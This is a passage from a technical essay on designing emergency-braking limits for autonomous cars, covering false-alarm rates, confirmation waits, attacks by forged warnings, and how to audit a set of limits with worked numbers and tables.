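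Even when a car brakes at the correct threshold, most of its emergency stops can be false alarms. Suppose a pedestrian is in the car's path in 1 of every 10,000 situations the car assesses. Its sensors detect 99% of these pedestrians and give a false alarm in 0.1% of the other situations. Ten million situations then produce 990 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only 9% of alarms are real. If the car should brake whenever the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 1%, it should brake at every alarm, although about ten in eleven will be false. Better sensors are the only way to reduce these errors without missing more pedestrians.

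### When to wait for confirmation

Waiting exposes some false alarms but leaves less room to act. Let *r* be the share of false alarms that the wait exposes, and let *H*₀ and *H*₁ be the harm averted by acting at once and after the wait. If the wait never leads the car to dismiss a real emergency, waiting is better than acting at once when

(1 − *p*)*rC* > *p*(*H*₀ − *H*₁).

Take a car at 20 m/s that can brake immediately at 9 m/s². Its sensors report a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, with a 9% chance that the report is true. In the table, the harm averted is proportional to the kinetic energy that braking removes before impact. The last two columns give the expected benefit per alarm, in units of harm:

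| Wait | Harm averted if real | False alarms exposed | Benefit if *C* = 1 | Benefit if *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0% | 8.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.3 s | 100 | 50% | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 s | 90 | 70% | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| 1 s | 45 | 90% | 4.0 | 3.1 |

The car can wait up to 0.39 seconds and still stop in time. Each further tenth of a second makes the impact faster if the pedestrian is real. The best of these waits is 0.3 seconds if false alarms do little harm and 0.5 seconds if they do more. A one-second wait, as in Uber's action suppression, is best only when a false alarm causes more than about 22 units of harm, which is over a fifth of the harm of hitting the pedestrian.

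A fixed wait is therefore a poor rule. The car should wait longer when it has distance to spare and not at all at the edge of its kernel.

### Limiting erratic behaviour without limiting strength

The car can also brake gently while it waits. If it slows at 3 m/s² for half a second and then brakes at 9 m/s², it stops with 1.4 metres to spare. If it instead holds its speed for that half second before braking hard, it hits the pedestrian at 23 km/h. Gentle braking extends the longest the car can wait and still stop in time from 0.39 to 0.61 seconds. If the car detects a false alarm within half a second, it has lost only about 5 km/h of speed.

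Stricter triggering conditions can prevent most false alarms. Suppose the car has two sensors with the error rates above and brakes hard only when both report a pedestrian. If their errors are independent, 99% of alarms are real instead of 9%, while the share of missed pedestrians rises from 1% to 2%. The errors are rarely independent, because fog or an unusual object can cause errors in both sensors. A sensible compromise is to brake gently when one sensor reports a pedestrian and fully when both do. If one sensor's report persists until the car has no room left to wait, the car should brake fully if the probability of a pedestrian is above the threshold.

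A design can end an emergency action once the danger is gone. If the car checks ten times a second and releases the brakes when the detection disappears, a false detection lasting 0.3 seconds slows it by about 10 km/h. A fixed maximum duration is more dangerous. Stopping from 20 m/s at 9 m/s² takes 2.2 seconds, so a one-second maximum would leave the car moving at 11 m/s.

A limit on frequency has the same weakness. If a car may brake hard only twice an hour, it cannot do so in a third real emergency within that hour, and the number of times it has already braked hard becomes part of its state. A better design reduces the car's speed after repeated false alarms. Ignoring jerk, a car that can brake only gently, at 3 m/s², needs 67 metres to stop from 20 m/s but only 17 metres from 10 m/s, which is less than the 22 metres a car with full brakes needs from 20 m/s. A slow car can therefore keep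 its full brakes and will hardly ever need them while engineers look for the fault.

### Mistakes and attackers

The strongest argument against emergency exceptions is that someone will trigger them when there is no emergency. An attacker can do more harm this way than random errors would, because the attacker can choose the worst moment for a false alarm, such as triggering a car's emergency brake when a lorry is close behind.

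If attackers send many forged warnings for every real one, *p* falls below the threshold, and the agent should no longer act on that kind of warning alone. No exception should depend only on a signal that anyone can forge. A second signal that the attacker does not control can raise *p* again.

Designers can also reduce *C* by limiting what the exception allows. In the earlier example of a failing bank, an agent allowed to move all of a company's money anywhere can lose everything to one forged message. If the agent can move the money only to a second account the company registered in advance, the same message causes only fees and some inconvenience. The emergency action still moves all the money, so it works just as well in a real emergency.

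Pek and Althoff's experiments with a malicious planner test part of this problem. Their software does not rely on the planner for safety, so a hacked planner cannot drive the car into an obstacle that the software has detected. But the software does rely on the sensors, and an attacker who could make the sensors report a false obstacle could trigger an escape plan. The experiments do not include such an attack.

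Attackers can also exploit an agent that keeps the limit. Someone who knows that a car never brakes hard can cause a crash by cutting in front of it. The designer has to compare the risks of keeping and removing the limit for the actual system.

### How to audit a set of limits

Before approving a set of limits, a designer can test which recoverable states it removes. For a system with few variables, a computer can calculate the full and restricted kernels on a grid. In a similar test of their filters, Kim and colleagues computed the viability kernel of a robot with four state variables and drew it over the states that each filter accepted. They then simulated the robot from a grid of starting positions one metre apart to see where each filter kept it safe.

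For larger systems, the designer has to sample states, taking them from driving records, near misses and simulated surprises. A planner then searches for an escape from each state, first using every physically possible action and then using only the permitted ones. If it finds an escape, the state is recoverable, provided the model is right. The planner can also miss escapes, so when it finds one only in the first search, the designer should check that state by a separate method, such as calculating the stopping distance.

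The next step is to list the lost states and estimate how often the agent enters them. For the car on the track with a braking limit of 1, the list is short:

| Speed | Free cells in lost states |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 or 5 |
| 4 | 6, 7, 8 or 9 |

The designer should count separate events, since one emergency can pass through several lost states. The count should come from an agent that already drives under the limits, because such an agent may have learned to keep longer gaps. If 100,000 trips contain no such event, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per 100,000 (the upper end of a 95% range). That may be too high for rare and severe accidents, in which case the designer needs simulated surprises as well as trip records.

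A designer can check ten limits jointly by starting with all ten at once, instead of testing each of their 1,023 combinations. Dropping a limit never shrinks the kernel, so if the full set removes no states from it, no smaller set does. If the full set does remove states, the designer can drop one limit at a time to see which change restores them.

Take a car at 20 m/s with the limits that Uber's car had in Tempe, and an obstacle that appears 50 metres ahead:

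| Limits in force | Stopping distance | Stops in time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s², 5 m/s³, 1 s wait | 62 m | No |
| Without the wait | 42 m | Yes |
| Without the jerk limit | 49 m | Yes |
| With braking of up to 9 m/s² | 59 m | No |

Removing the jerk limit would save this car, but with just over 1 metre to spare, and a brake lag of a tenth of a second would use that up. Stronger brakes alone would not save it. The designer should repeat the audit whenever a limit or the machine itself changes, for example when a car gets new tyres or carries a heavier load.
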